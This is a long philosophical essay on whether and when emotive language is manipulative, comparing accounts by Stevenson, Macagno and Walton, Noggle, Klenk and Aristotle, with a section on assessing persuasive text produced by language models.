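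Slurs are the best evidence that emotive words can work through something other than a missing premise. Macagno and Rossi, drawing on the philosopher Christopher Hom, note that slurs seem to insult even inside a question, a conditional or a denial. Saying "Bob isn't a traitor" clears Bob of the charge, but someone who uses an ethnic slur to say that Bob doesn't belong to a group has still insulted the group. In *Slurring Perspectives* (2013), Elisabeth Camp proposes that this happens because using a slur signals allegiance to a perspective on the whole group, a way of thinking in which some features of its members stand out and are used to explain what they do. Disproving one belief about the group leaves the perspective largely intact. Camp's account also helps explain why people can feel complicit just from hearing a slur, since understanding it involves briefly seeing the group that way.

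Macagno and Rossi instead explain the evaluation as part of the word's definition or of what people in a culture typically associate with its target. They say, for example, that foolishness is part of what "bimbo" means. This works for a direct insult but less well for "She's no bimbo". That remark denies that the woman is foolish, yet many people would object to it because it still relies on a demeaning way of sorting women.

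Jennifer Saul has studied *dogwhistles*, expressions that affect part of an audience in a way that others, or even the people affected, do not notice. An overt dogwhistle has a second message that some hearers are meant to recognise. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union address, many evangelical Christians recognised the words of a hymn. A covert dogwhistle affects people without their realising it. Saul's main example is a television advertisement from the 1988 presidential campaign. It showed the face of William Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave from a Massachusetts prison, but did not mention race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that white voters' racial resentment influenced their support for George H. W. Bush more before Jesse Jackson publicly called the Horton campaign racist than afterwards.

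Saul uses this finding against Stanley. If a covert dogwhistle worked by adding a claim to the shared background, pointing the claim out should not weaken its effect on people who already believed it. She thinks the effect depends on people not noticing it, which suggests that the speaker influences them without communicating a claim. This account is closer to Stevenson's causal view. The evidence is disputed. Gregory Huber and John Lapinski found in experiments published in 2006 that implicit racial appeals were no more effective than explicit ones.

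### Whether audiences draw the inference

An analyst can come up with a plausible argument behind almost any word, so her reconstruction might describe only her own thinking. Curtis's review raises a related worry that schemes are the wrong tool, because emotive words, like ambiguous ones, can occur in almost any pattern of reasoning, and there is no distinctively emotive pattern for a scheme to capture.

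One of Macagno and Walton's own examples supports him. In 2008 they used the same schemes to analyse the reasoning of a woman who says she will marry Sean because he is "handsome, bright and incredibly rich". None of these words is loaded in the way "traitor" is. The schemes fit any description that bears on a choice, so they cannot explain what is special about loaded words. They can still help an assessor, who needs to know what a word assumes and may not need a theory of why it sounds harsh.

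Curtis also cites Stevenson's distinction between words whose emotional charge depends on what they refer to and words whose charge does not. "War" is charged because people dread wars, while the charge of "beast", when it means only an animal, doesn't come from the animal itself. The method works best on words of the first kind, such as "war" or "traitor", because an analyst can usually say which facts would justify the feeling. When a speaker says "cur" instead of "dog", there may be nothing to write out except that the speaker dislikes the dog.

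Several published reconstructions go beyond what the words support. In a 2009 speech on health care, Barack Obama said that "key stakeholders" now favoured reform. Macagno and Walton take "stakeholders" to presuppose that these supporters were acting out of commitment to the state. But in ordinary English a stakeholder is anyone with an interest, financial or otherwise, in the outcome. Their reading of "special interests" in the same speech is more convincing, because that phrase does attribute a selfish motive, and Obama went on to say that his opponents profited from rising costs.

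"Behemoth" is another doubtful case. Trump used the word for the economies of South Korea and Germany while complaining that the United States protected both countries. Macagno and Walton read it as implying that the two countries are dangerous because they want to devour others, as the biblical monster might. Macagno and Rossi say in a footnote that the word usually suggests something bigger than it should be. That fits Trump's complaint better, because his point was that rich countries were not paying for their defence.

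The 2019 paper acknowledges that its abstract model cannot account for the effectiveness of emotive words, and that a judgement is only one of the conditions for an emotion. It suggests that the emotion acts as a shortcut, taking the hearer from the word to a conclusion without the steps in between. Macagno (2013), in *What we hide in words*, had already combined schemes with such emotional shortcuts. If this is right, few people who hear "traitor" work through seven steps. The reconstruction then sets out what would have to be true for the hearer's reaction to be justified, not what went through her mind.

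Curtis raises a more basic doubt about whether emotive language persuades people at all. It might have little effect or even alienate them. He points out that advertising agencies have an interest in exaggerating the power of emotional advertising because they sell it. He leaves the question to experimental psychology, but thinks it should be answered before much work goes into the logic of emotive words. Eight months after his review, Walton and Macagno (2015) again called such language extremely powerful in a post about *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, and wrote that everyone is susceptible to it daily. They may be right, but reconstructing arguments cannot show how strongly emotive language affects people.

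To reduce the risk of inventing the claim, an analyst can add a denial of it and check whether the speaker could still mean what he said. "He is a traitor, but he never broke faith with anyone" is close to a contradiction, so calling someone a traitor does commit the speaker to claiming a betrayal. "The firm threw 40 people onto the street, each with six months' pay" is strained but possible, which suggests that a speaker who uses the phrase only hints that the workers left without pay. "South Korea is an economic behemoth, and it threatens nobody" is natural, so the analysts added the idea of a threat themselves.

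This problem is worse for the perspective view, because a critic who doesn't have to name a claim can attribute almost any outlook to a speaker. Records of how people use a word help somewhat. Macagno and Walton suggest searching large collections of text for the contexts in which a word most often appears, and the same search would give evidence of what Beaver and Stanley call resonances. It could show that "welfare" often appears near mentions of particular groups of people, but not what a particular reader felt or concluded when reading the word in a sentence about budgets.

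### Writing out the assumptions

An assessor who accepts this view should leave a loaded word in place and write out what it assumes, whereas under Stevenson's theory she would remove the word and look at what is left. She should list only assumptions that pass the denial check, and mark those that the phrase merely hints at. Then she should look for support in the text, or for good grounds to think that the intended readers already accept the point. Here is how that might work for three ways of describing the dismissals.

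| Wording | What it assumes or suggests | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "betrayed its staff" | The firm broke faith with them | A report of the written promise that nobody would lose their job |
| "threw 40 people onto the street" | The firm acted callously; a hint that it gave no notice or pay | Details of the notice and pay, and of how the firm told people |
| "let 40 staff go" | A hint that nothing harsh happened | The same details |

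A text can pass this test however strong its language is, provided that it supplies the facts behind its words. Even the calmly worded last row would fail if the firm had given no notice. How people use the word "betrayed" determines both its emotive charge and what it commits a text to, whatever the writer intended.

A text that fails the test makes a claim without supporting it. On Macagno and Walton's account, the text is manipulative only if there is something more, such as wording that discourages readers from asking for that support. For slurs and words like "regime", the assessor may have to describe an outlook instead of listing claims, and two careful assessors could well describe it differently.

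## The view that manipulation lies in unfitting emotion or careless influence

A campaigner and the marketing manager of a rival company could both write that the firm betrayed its staff, and both could cite the broken promise to support the word. Suppose the campaigner is angry on the workers' behalf, while the manager thinks the dismissals were reasonable and only wants the firm's customers. Many people would say the manager is manipulating his readers and the campaigner is not. Their words and evidence are the same, so the difference must be in the speakers.

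Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that he himself thinks are wrong for them. Michael Klenk holds instead that a manipulator does not care whether his way of influencing people shows them any reasons.

### Emotions that fall short of an ideal

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone else's levers further from these ideals.

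An emotion can be unfitting in several ways. It may rest on a false belief, as Othello's jealousy does when Iago convinces him that Desdemona has been unfaithful. It may be the wrong kind of emotion, as when Mary has to cancel a picnic and Peter has grounds to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make him angry. An emotion can also give something more attention than it deserves. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that her anxiety will make her give in. What he says about her job may be true, and her worry may be justified, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

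Noggle mentions loaded language as a way of influencing beliefs. Words with the right connotations can raise a suspicion without asserting anything, or make some known facts stand out more than others. So the phrase "threw 40 people onto the street" could influence both beliefs and emotions.

The same methods can also move people towards the ideal. Noggle thinks it is not manipulative to describe starving children in Rwanda vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. He calls this "non-rational counselling". On this view, the speaker in Stevenson's dole example manipulates nobody if he thinks the poor deserve the sympathy he arouses.

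For this reason Noggle rejects any definition that lists certain kinds of influence as manipulative in themselves. Two examples from the philosopher Anne Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* support him. In the first, Janice's father wants her to cancel a holiday in Brazil because he thinks she should save her money. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her repeatedly that she did wrong and should return it. Again she feels guilty and does as he asks. Only the first father is manipulative, because he makes her feel guilt he knows she doesn't deserve. A program that counted appeals to guilt would give both fathers the same score.

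### A frightening warning

Suppose a union officer writes to the 360 workers the firm kept on: "You're next. Don't sign a new lease this year." If the board plans to close the site in March, the fear she arouses rests on a true belief and concerns something that matters to anyone considering a lease. Her blunt wording may help, since some people would ignore a calm memo giving the closing date. If there is no such plan and the firm is doing well, the fear is misplaced. If the board plans to cut another ten jobs, some worry is reasonable, but telling all 360 that they are next exaggerates the danger.

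However, Noggle's verdict on the officer depends on what she believes. If she has misread the accounts and sincerely expects the site to close, she frightens people needlessly but does not manipulate them. If she thinks their jobs are safe and wants to frighten them into joining the union, she acts manipulatively, even if the board has just secretly voted to close the site.

The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that people often treat it as a textbook case of manipulation, although it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. By his 1996 definition, it was manipulative if its makers thought the fear was out of proportion to the danger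 Goldwater posed. A viewer cannot tell from the advertisement alone whether they thought so.

### Whose ideals, and whose interests

Noggle considered three standards for what someone ought to believe, want or feel: an objective one, the target's own, and the influencer's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for every emotion, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He chose the influencer's standard for two reasons. First, it makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is. Second, it means that the influencer can always tell whether he is acting manipulatively, and Noggle thought it made little sense to forbid something that people could do without knowing it.

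Barnhill at first accepted this choice, but the definition she published in 2014 refers to "ideals" without saying whose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. She also invented a case that is awkward for Noggle's view. Maria, an extreme narcissist, has no opinion about what is rationally or morally ideal for anyone else, so she cannot try to make other people fall short of her ideals for them.

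Barnhill's main amendment concerns self-interest. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions, such as invading a country, will get him re-elected. The adviser knows that the president ought to feel more guilt and compassion. Barnhill still thinks this is bad advice rather than manipulation, because it appeals to the president's own interests. But she can't say that manipulation always harms its target, since a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine manipulates him for his own good. She therefore requires that the shortfall be of a kind that is typically not in the person's interest, or is likely not to be in the present case.

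Suppose the firm's managers tell the remaining 360 workers that there will be more bonus money now that 40 colleagues have gone. If the managers think this will make the workers care too little about those colleagues, they are acting manipulatively by Noggle's definition but probably not by Barnhill's. An advertisement that uses greed to draw people into a fraudulent investment would be manipulative by both definitions, because their greed is likely to lose them money. Barnhill's amendment fits the case of the adviser, but an assessor who adopts it has to judge each reader's interests as well as the emotion.

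### Werner's objections to the influencer's standard

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that Noggle's choice of standard wrongly excludes some people from counting as manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student with elaborate condescension to make her fear his group. The principal sincerely believes this fear is good for her because it reminds her of what he regards as her place. On Noggle's account, he is probably not manipulating her. Noggle accepted a similar result in 1996, when he said that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator but may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist.

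Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they best serve him. Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions for his own benefit without trying to move them away from what he considers ideal. The more selfish someone's view of what is good for others, the less likely he is to count as manipulative on this account. Werner finds this backwards. It is also a serious problem for assessing propaganda with the account, since many propagandists believe what they say.

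Another of Werner's objections is weaker. He imagines that the principal still thinks it would be better for the student to stay uneducated, but is once helpful and respectful to her out of professional habit. Werner reads Noggle's account as counting this kindness as manipulation. But Noggle defines manipulation by the intention to lead someone astray, and the principal need not have that intention when he acts out of habit, even if he expects his kindness to do harm.

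Werner's last point is about practical guidance. Noggle admitted that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone has acted manipulatively. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle therefore hoped that people would examine their own intentions. Werner replies that even a conscientious person would not know what to look for. She may ignore how the reader differs from her if she asks what she would want to feel in the reader's place, but if she instead imagines having all the reader's values, she is no longer applying her own ideals.

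One way out is to use an objective standard, as Jason Hanna does. Werner reports that Noggle partly adopted this approach in 2018. He kept the influencer's standard for judging whether a person is guilty of manipulation, but suggested objective criteria for public policy, such as whether health professionals should use particular ways of steering patients' choices. Werner objects that this would split the concept in two. He also finds it odd that, on a purely objective view, one person could manipulate another into a state that both sincerely believe, after reflection, to be ideal. These objections are good reasons for caution about accusing anyone of manipulation, but they matter less to someone who wants to know whether a leaflet frightens people more than the facts justify.

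### Manipulating people with good reasons

The philosopher Moti Gorin has argued that manipulators can work through people's reasoning without damaging it. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, credits him with documenting many such cases and gives two examples. A politician who cares nothing for the environment discovers that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Another politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. Their anger is reasonable, but their protests put off his supporters and undecided voters, as he planned, which helps his campaign. Klenk thinks both politicians are manipulative, although neither tries to make anyone reason badly or feel an inappropriate emotion.

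Noggle's account handles these cases better than Klenk allows. If the environmental politician wants voters to think that she will act on her arguments, and she won't, she is trying to give them a false belief. If she intends to act on them, it is less clear that she has manipulated anyone. The sexist politician resembles a character in one of Noggle's footnotes who is competing with a chemist for someone's affection. At dinner she mentions a new discovery to the chemist, knowing that he will talk about it at length and annoy the person they both want. The discovery is real and interests him, but she mentions it to distract him from what matters that evening. The sexist politician likewise wants his opponents to think about his remarks instead of how to beat him.

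Still, these replies rely on facts beyond whether an emotion fits its object. An assessor who asked only whether the remarks deserved anger would find nothing wrong with the politician's tactic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gorin's conclusion that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". This means the manipulator's method is not guided by what the target has reason to do, though it may happen to give her good reasons.

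### Pressure and the Mistake Account

Nagging is a problem for Noggle's 1996 account because it can work without causing a false belief or a misplaced emotion. A parent who buys a teenager a new phone after weeks of requests may know what is happening and still think the purchase is a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Noggle answers this problem in his 2025 book with the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery does this by giving the person a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure does it by producing *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement.

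This would explain how a charity could manipulate someone with repeated, accurate letters if she finally gave money that she thought she should keep. But she might instead decide that a small donation was worth making to stop the letters. She would then be acting on her judgement, yet many people would still say that the charity had manipulated her. The encyclopedia says that it remains to be seen whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will convince, and refers readers to criticism in Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book. The debate continues in the Journal of Practical Ethics, whose *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) includes a paper by Noggle on the four main elements of his theory and one by Cohen on whether manipulation is wrong in itself.

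### Influence that does not care about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulation lies in what the manipulator fails to care about, and that Noggle was wrong to look for something the manipulator tries to do to his target. Someone who persuades another person wants her to change her mind because she sees reasons to, whereas a manipulator uses whatever works. He may offer good reasons, but only because they are effective.

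Klenk states this as two conditions and says that a manipulator violates at least one of them. In slightly simplified form:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person for doing what the influencer wanted, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. The method the influencer chose would reveal reasons to her.

A method reveals reasons if it helps a person to act, think or feel as the reasons support, and to do so because she recognises them. Klenk allows that methods other than argument can do this, such as a picture or a display of emotion, so the description of starving children could also pass his test. He compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech that shows no regard for whether it is true.

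Klenk's account and Noggle's disagree about people who are sincere but careless. Suppose a shop steward, furious about the dismissals, quickly writes a post saying that the firm threw 40 people onto the street. She thinks every reader ought to be as angry as she is, but she never considers whether the phrase will help them see why. Noggle would not call her manipulative. Klenk would, if she would have used the phrase whether or not it revealed any reasons. He thinks it is an advantage of his account that people can manipulate without planning to, as when they sulk because they badly want their way. But the account also seems to cover much harmless talk. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and bantering friends manipulate each other, and says that this is not always wrong. If so, calling a text manipulative in his sense is not enough to criticize the text.

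Someone can also try carefully to reveal reasons and fail. A personnel officer might spend days on an honest explanation of the redundancy terms, meaning to show people their reasons, but nobody can follow it, so it reveals none. Taken literally, Klenk's second condition would wrongly make her a manipulator. His informal statement, that a manipulator does not care whether his method reveals reasons, avoids this result and is the better version to use.

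Suppose an advertising agency tests 20 versions of a warning about burglars and keeps the one that sells the most alarms. Its staff take great care, but only over sales, so they are still negligent in Klenk's technical sense, which is a lack of concern about revealing reasons. Klenk's account also rightly counts Iago as a manipulator, since he violates both of its conditions. But "negligent" is a strange description of him, because he chooses insinuations that he knows will mislead Othello, and chooses them for that reason, so he cares a great deal about what his words reveal. Noggle's account better explains what is wrong with Iago, though Klenk's is better for the agency.

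### Whose intention lies behind a model's text

Several philosophers had already argued that manipulation requires less intention than Noggle's account suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron, who thinks it is enough to aim to get another person to do something and be reckless about how. She adds that the manipulator need not be aware of that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but it seems plausible that she is manipulating them into it.

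These cases still involve a person with motives. The encyclopedia then describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. It could end up with methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. With a language model, the intention might belong to the user who writes the instruction, the developer who trains the model, or the model itself.

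Sometimes the user clearly has a view about which emotions the reader ought to feel. If a manager thinks that the dismissed workers did nothing wrong, but tells a model to write a letter that makes them feel to blame, he is trying to arouse guilt that he considers undeserved. On Noggle's account he acts manipulatively and the model is his instrument. An instruction such as "Be as persuasive as you can", which Hackenburg and colleagues used in their experiments, is harder to classify. It doesn't specify which emotions the reader ought to feel, and the person who wrote it may have no view, in which case Noggle's definition can't be applied. Klenk's definition is easier to apply, because a user who asks for an effect and accepts any means shows little concern about whether the means reveal reasons.

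The developer's part is often more indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues had a program pick the draft reply most likely to shift the user's opinion, and it would have sent that draft even if the draft had revealed no reasons. The procedure therefore violates Klenk's first condition even when the selected reply is accurate and full of evidence. A reader could not detect the violation from the reply alone, because it lies in how the program chose the reply.

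It is unclear whether the model has any view of what a reader ought to feel. Klenk's account would instead require it to lack concern, but a lack of concern is a fault only in something that could have taken care. Nobody considers rain negligent, for example. One can trace the fault to careless designers, or say only that the model selects its words without regard to reasons, as the program above does. The latter claim is about behaviour, so an assessor can test it without deciding whether the model has a mind.

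### Whether Klenk's account is easier to apply

Klenk argues that his account makes manipulation easier to detect because it concerns what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. Researchers can represent such claims in a causal model. Roughly, it is a sign of manipulation if the influencer could have used a method that reveals reasons but chose one that does not.

This kind of test is much easier to run on a language model than on a columnist, because nobody can make a columnist write the same column again under different conditions. An assessor could ask a model many times for a leaflet about the dismissals, sometimes telling it that the firm broke a written promise and paid nothing, and sometimes that the firm made no promise and gave everyone six months' pay. If the model wrote "threw onto the street" equally often in both cases, its choice of the phrase would not depend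 on the facts that could justify it.

A difference between the two sets of leaflets would be harder to interpret. The model might drop the phrase when the workers were well paid because readers would then find it unconvincing, and Klenk objects to choosing words for their effect in this way. To separate the two explanations, the assessor would need a phrase that persuades readers without showing them reasons, which would have to be tested on readers.

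Klenk's paper also leaves the central idea vague. He admits that it is an open question what revealing reasons involves, and he does not work through a causal model of any real case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for all accounts that define manipulation by its bad effect on people's reasoning: they need to specify which kinds of reason count, such as moral reasons or reasons of self-interest. A worker might learn from the warning about closure that it is prudent to look for another job, but not that his colleagues need him to stay and fight. Someone who has only a printed leaflet, with no access to the model or the instruction, knows as little about how its words were chosen as about what the writer intended. Klenk's account is therefore easier to apply than Noggle's mainly for someone who can run the system again.

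### Working without an agreed definition

Two books from 2025 suggest that an assessor may not have to choose between these accounts. In one of them, Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a machine. How well that comparison fits depends on features such as whether the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, whether it is hidden, and whether the person would have wanted its effects. An intention to treat the person this way is another such feature. A model's text could therefore be fairly manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, and an assessor should report a degree rather than a yes or no. Cohen also holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it to put each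 other at ease. An assessor would therefore need a further argument to count a high score on his features against a text.

Cass Sunstein, who writes about law and public policy, also doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. But he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, which he applies to AI among other things, and argues that an approximate definition is enough to pick out the forms that governments should regulate. Barnhill made a similar suggestion in 2022. She thinks that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

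### Two tests for a text

Following Noggle's account, an assessor could ask whether the facts warrant the emotion a text arouses. She would name the emotion and its object, work out what would have to be true for the emotion to be fitting, and check whether that is true. She would then ask whether the emotion is too strong, and whether it draws attention to something relevant to the reader's decision. For "You're next", she would look for evidence that the firm plans to close the site, and consider how many jobs are at risk. This test uses the facts as the standard, whereas Noggle's 1996 definition uses the writer's opinion of them. It resembles the objective criteria he later suggested for policy. The test shows whether the fear is misplaced, but not whether the union officer is at fault.

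People will often disagree about how strong an emotion should be. Barnhill observes that people who disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative may be disagreeing about how much sadness its events deserve. Similarly, two assessors could agree that the 40 workers received six months' pay and still disagree about whether readers should be outraged. They should record that disagreement instead of averaging their judgements.

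Klenk's account suggests asking whether someone chose the wording because it helps readers see reasons. Most of the evidence is outside the text, in the instruction, the rejected drafts and the rule for choosing among drafts. An instruction to make readers understand a danger counts in the writer's favour, whereas an instruction to frighten them by any means counts against the writer.

The two tests can give opposite results. A charity might have a model write 50 descriptions of a real famine and send out whichever one raises the most money. If that description is accurate, the pity it arouses is warranted, but the charity chose it for its effect on donations. A man who sincerely believes that a harmless vaccine is deadly might take great trouble to show his readers what he takes to be reasons for fear, but their fear would be unwarranted.

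## The view that emotive language is a proper part of argument

Noggle and Klenk both accept that someone can arouse an emotion without manipulating anyone. A much older tradition in rhetoric goes further and holds that arousing an emotion can be part of making a case, and that a calm description of something terrible can be a bad one.

### Aristotle on the grounds of emotions

Aristotle says in *Rhetoric* that a speech can persuade through the character the speaker shows, its arguments, and the emotions it stirs in the audience. He defines emotions as feelings that come with pain or pleasure and change people in ways that affect their judgements. To arouse an emotion, a speaker must know what state of mind people are in when they feel it, whom they feel it towards, and on what grounds.

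In Aristotle's account, argument can change emotions because they depend on judgements about the situation. He defines anger as a painful impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight to oneself or one's friends, and pity as pain at a serious harm to someone who doesn't deserve it, of a kind that might also happen to us. A speaker can therefore weaken an emotion by correcting the judgement behind it. Aristotle observes that people calm down when they learn that an offender acted involuntarily, or when they decide that they were in the wrong themselves. If a speaker shows that a man deserved his misfortune, the judges will be unable to pity him.

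A speaker can also arouse an emotion by giving evidence that the situation warrants it. Aristotle advises speakers who want to frighten an audience to make them feel they really are in danger, by pointing out that the same thing has happened to stronger people or to people like them. The union officer who wrote "You're next" could do this by reporting that the firm's owners closed two sites last year that were more profitable than the workers' own. This would frighten the workers and also be an independent reason to worry.

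Stevenson could agree, since on his theory the report changes the workers' attitudes by changing their beliefs. In *The role of emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, the philosopher Jamie Dow (2008) attributes to Aristotle the stronger view that arousing people's emotions can itself give them proper grounds for a conclusion. On one reading, a judge who pities an injured man sees his suffering as serious and undeserved, and both points bear on how much compensation the man should get.

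### Fear in a burning house

A tenant who wakes up in a burning house and feels afraid is not being irrational. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, and the fire is dangerous, so her fear is *fitting*. An emotion is fitting when its object is the way the emotion makes it seem. Noggle's ideal that emotions should suit the situation is a version of this idea. If the tenant saw flames on the stairs and felt nothing, she would be missing something, even if she could correctly report that the house was on fire.

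Suppose a neighbour shouts to a half-asleep tenant, "Get out or you'll burn to death!" He could have said, "There is a fire on the lower floor." The second sentence is true and less emotive, but it is a worse warning because she may not take the danger as seriously as she should. Aristotle says that fear makes people think about what they can do, as long as they have some hope of escape. The shout may therefore help the tenant think about whether she can escape by the back stairs.

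An emotion can fit a situation and still be unhelpful. If a tenant in a burning building is too frightened to move, a firefighter should speak to her calmly, even though she still has good reason to be afraid. Defenders of emotive language can accept this. They need only claim that a speaker who arouses a fitting emotion with accurate words has not distorted anything, and that less emotive words would sometimes leave the audience worse informed about what matters, as they would in a warning about the fire.

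### Words that describe and judge at once

Many emotive words also convey a lot of information. Someone who calls a person cruel condemns him, but also says that he makes others suffer and either enjoys it or doesn't care. A dentist who hurts her patients while doing her best to spare them pain is not cruel. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such words *thick terms* and contrast them with thin terms such as "good" and "wrong", which express a judgment but give little description.

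Thick terms such as "cruel" are a problem for anyone who wants to remove a word's emotive charge and keep its descriptive meaning. "He caused suffering" is no substitute for "he was cruel", because a dentist can cause suffering without being cruel. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that one could in principle separate the description in such a word from the evaluation. If so, a neutral phrase could pick out the same acts, though it might be long and awkward. John McDowell doubted this. A manager might be cruel by mocking a stammer, by making a sick man stand through a meeting, or by dismissing someone by text message during her mother's funeral. McDowell worried that these acts may have nothing in common that a person could recognise without understanding why people condemn cruelty. If he is right, no neutral phrase will pick out exactly the same acts.

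This does not justify every use of a thick term. "Blasphemous", like "cruel", both describes and judges, but someone who sees nothing wrong with mocking a god has good reason not to use it. A writer who calls the manager cruel needs to say what he did. Once the writer has done so, deleting "cruel" may make the text less accurate as well as less emotional.

### "Massacre", "incident" and euphemism

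Suppose soldiers shoot dead 30 villagers, and an editor changes "massacre" to "incident" in a report of it, perhaps to remove a bias. "Massacre" means the killing of many people who could not defend themselves, whereas "incident" could also describe a broken window. If it is established that the villagers were unarmed, the change adds a bias, because it withholds the most important facts and suggests that nothing very serious happened. If it is still unclear whether the villagers were armed and firing, "massacre" assumes that they were not, and the editor is right to avoid it.

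She does not have to choose between those two words. "Soldiers shot dead 30 unarmed villagers" contains no loaded word, and it will horrify most readers because of what it reports. This weakens the claim that charged language is required here, since the sentence leaves out little that readers need. The claim is more convincing for a headline or a later mention, where the writer has room for only a word or two and "massacre" may be the most accurate short name. Even the full sentence may not be neutral, a question researchers have studied by trying to write neutral versions of texts.

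In Aristotle's time, the sophist Bryson claimed that no language is foul, because a speaker means the same thing whichever words he uses. Aristotle replied that one word can describe a thing more accurately or more vividly than another, and that two words can show the same thing in different lights. In Greek legend, Orestes kills his mother because she murdered his father. A poet can truthfully call him either a "mother-slayer" or his "father's avenger".

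Like "elimination" in Orwell's example, many euphemisms are accurate but too general. Aristotle notes that a speaker can say a thief "took" something or that he "plundered" his victim. "Took" is accurate, but it would also describe a customer who has paid. Other euphemisms put a thing in a more respectable category, as when the pirates of Aristotle's day called themselves "purveyors". Aristotle also tells of the poet Simonides, who refused to write an ode for the winner of a mule race because the fee was too small, but said he disliked writing about half-asses. When the winner offered enough money, Simonides hailed the mules as "daughters of storm-footed steeds", which was true but left out their donkey parents.

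Flat prose can also mislead through its tone. Aristotle says that a speaker should not talk casually about weighty matters or solemnly about trivial ones. Readers take a writer's tone as a sign of how serious something is. If the landlord of the burning house sends a message about "a thermal event affecting the stairs", the message is not literally false and contains no emotive words, but a tenant who reads it may not realize that the situation is urgent.

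Many euphemisms mislead nobody. When a hospital tells a family that someone has passed away, they know the person has died, and the gentler phrase spares them a little pain. A euphemism misleads when readers can't easily work out the harsh fact behind it, or can't tell how harsh it was.

### Garsten's defence of passion in politics

Bryan Garsten, in *Saving Persuasion* (2006), defends a politics in which citizens try to change one another's minds by appealing to passions, and sometimes even to prejudices, as well as to reason. He traces the modern suspicion of rhetoric to Thomas Hobbes, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant. Hobbes doubted that people share any standard for judging public questions, and Rousseau wanted citizens to consult their own consciences rather than one another's opinions. Garsten prefers Aristotle and Cicero. He argues that the appeals that seem most dangerous,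 such as those to emotion, religious values and the loyalties of particular communities, can also bring out people's capacity for good judgement.

One reason to agree with him is that people judge with the values they already have. If the firm still owes the 40 workers their last month's wages, a campaigner speaking in a chapel might remind the congregation that scripture forbids withholding a poor labourer's pay. She would be appealing to a commitment that many citizens do not share, and probably stirring some indignation. But she would also be giving her listeners a reason that counts by their own standards, and showing more interest in what they believe than a speaker who used only arguments suited to any audience.

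Appeals to prejudice are harder to defend than appeals to passion. A speaker who plays on a crowd's dislike of immigrants to win approval for the dismissals also starts from what his listeners feel, but dislike is not a fitting response to the 40 people who lost their jobs. The argument from fitting emotion therefore supports Garsten on passion but not on prejudice. Garsten would need to show that open contest between speakers tends to correct prejudices, which may not happen when everyone in the room shares them.

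A review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* objects that Garsten mostly describes rhetoric as talking to people rather than with them. His extended modern example is a series of speeches by Lyndon Johnson, whose audiences could only listen. The objection matters because the best defence of emotional speech assumes that someone can answer it. The reviewer also criticises Garsten for accepting that transparency is not always best in politics. An appeal that the speaker has to disguise is harder for listeners to question, and so harder to defend as a way of bringing out their judgement.

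### How a fitting emotion can still mislead

An emotion can be fitting in kind but too strong. The workers' fear would be too strong if the union officer wrote "You're next" to all 360 when only ten jobs were at risk. Defenders can reply that such fear is not fully fitting, although people may still disagree about how much fear the danger warrants. Aristotle also notices that listeners lose their sense of proportion as they become more emotional. They forgive an angry man for calling a wrong "colossal", and they approve of language that would otherwise seem excessive once a speaker has stirred them deeply.

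A fitting and proportionate emotion can also distract people from other considerations. The Berggruen Institute's *Aristotle on Emotions and Emotion Proof*, which announces a lecture by Dow, asks how a speaker can avoid drawing more attention to something than it merits as evidence. Suppose a court must decide which of two men started the fire. The jurors rightly pity the tenant who lost her home, but their pity has no bearing on who did it, and it may make them impatient to convict somebody. Aristotle advises speakers not to offer a formal argument while they are rousing feeling, because the argument will either destroy the feeling or have no effect. If he is right that the two compete, an emotional passage may leave listeners less able to follow the reasoning around it, even when the emotion is justified.

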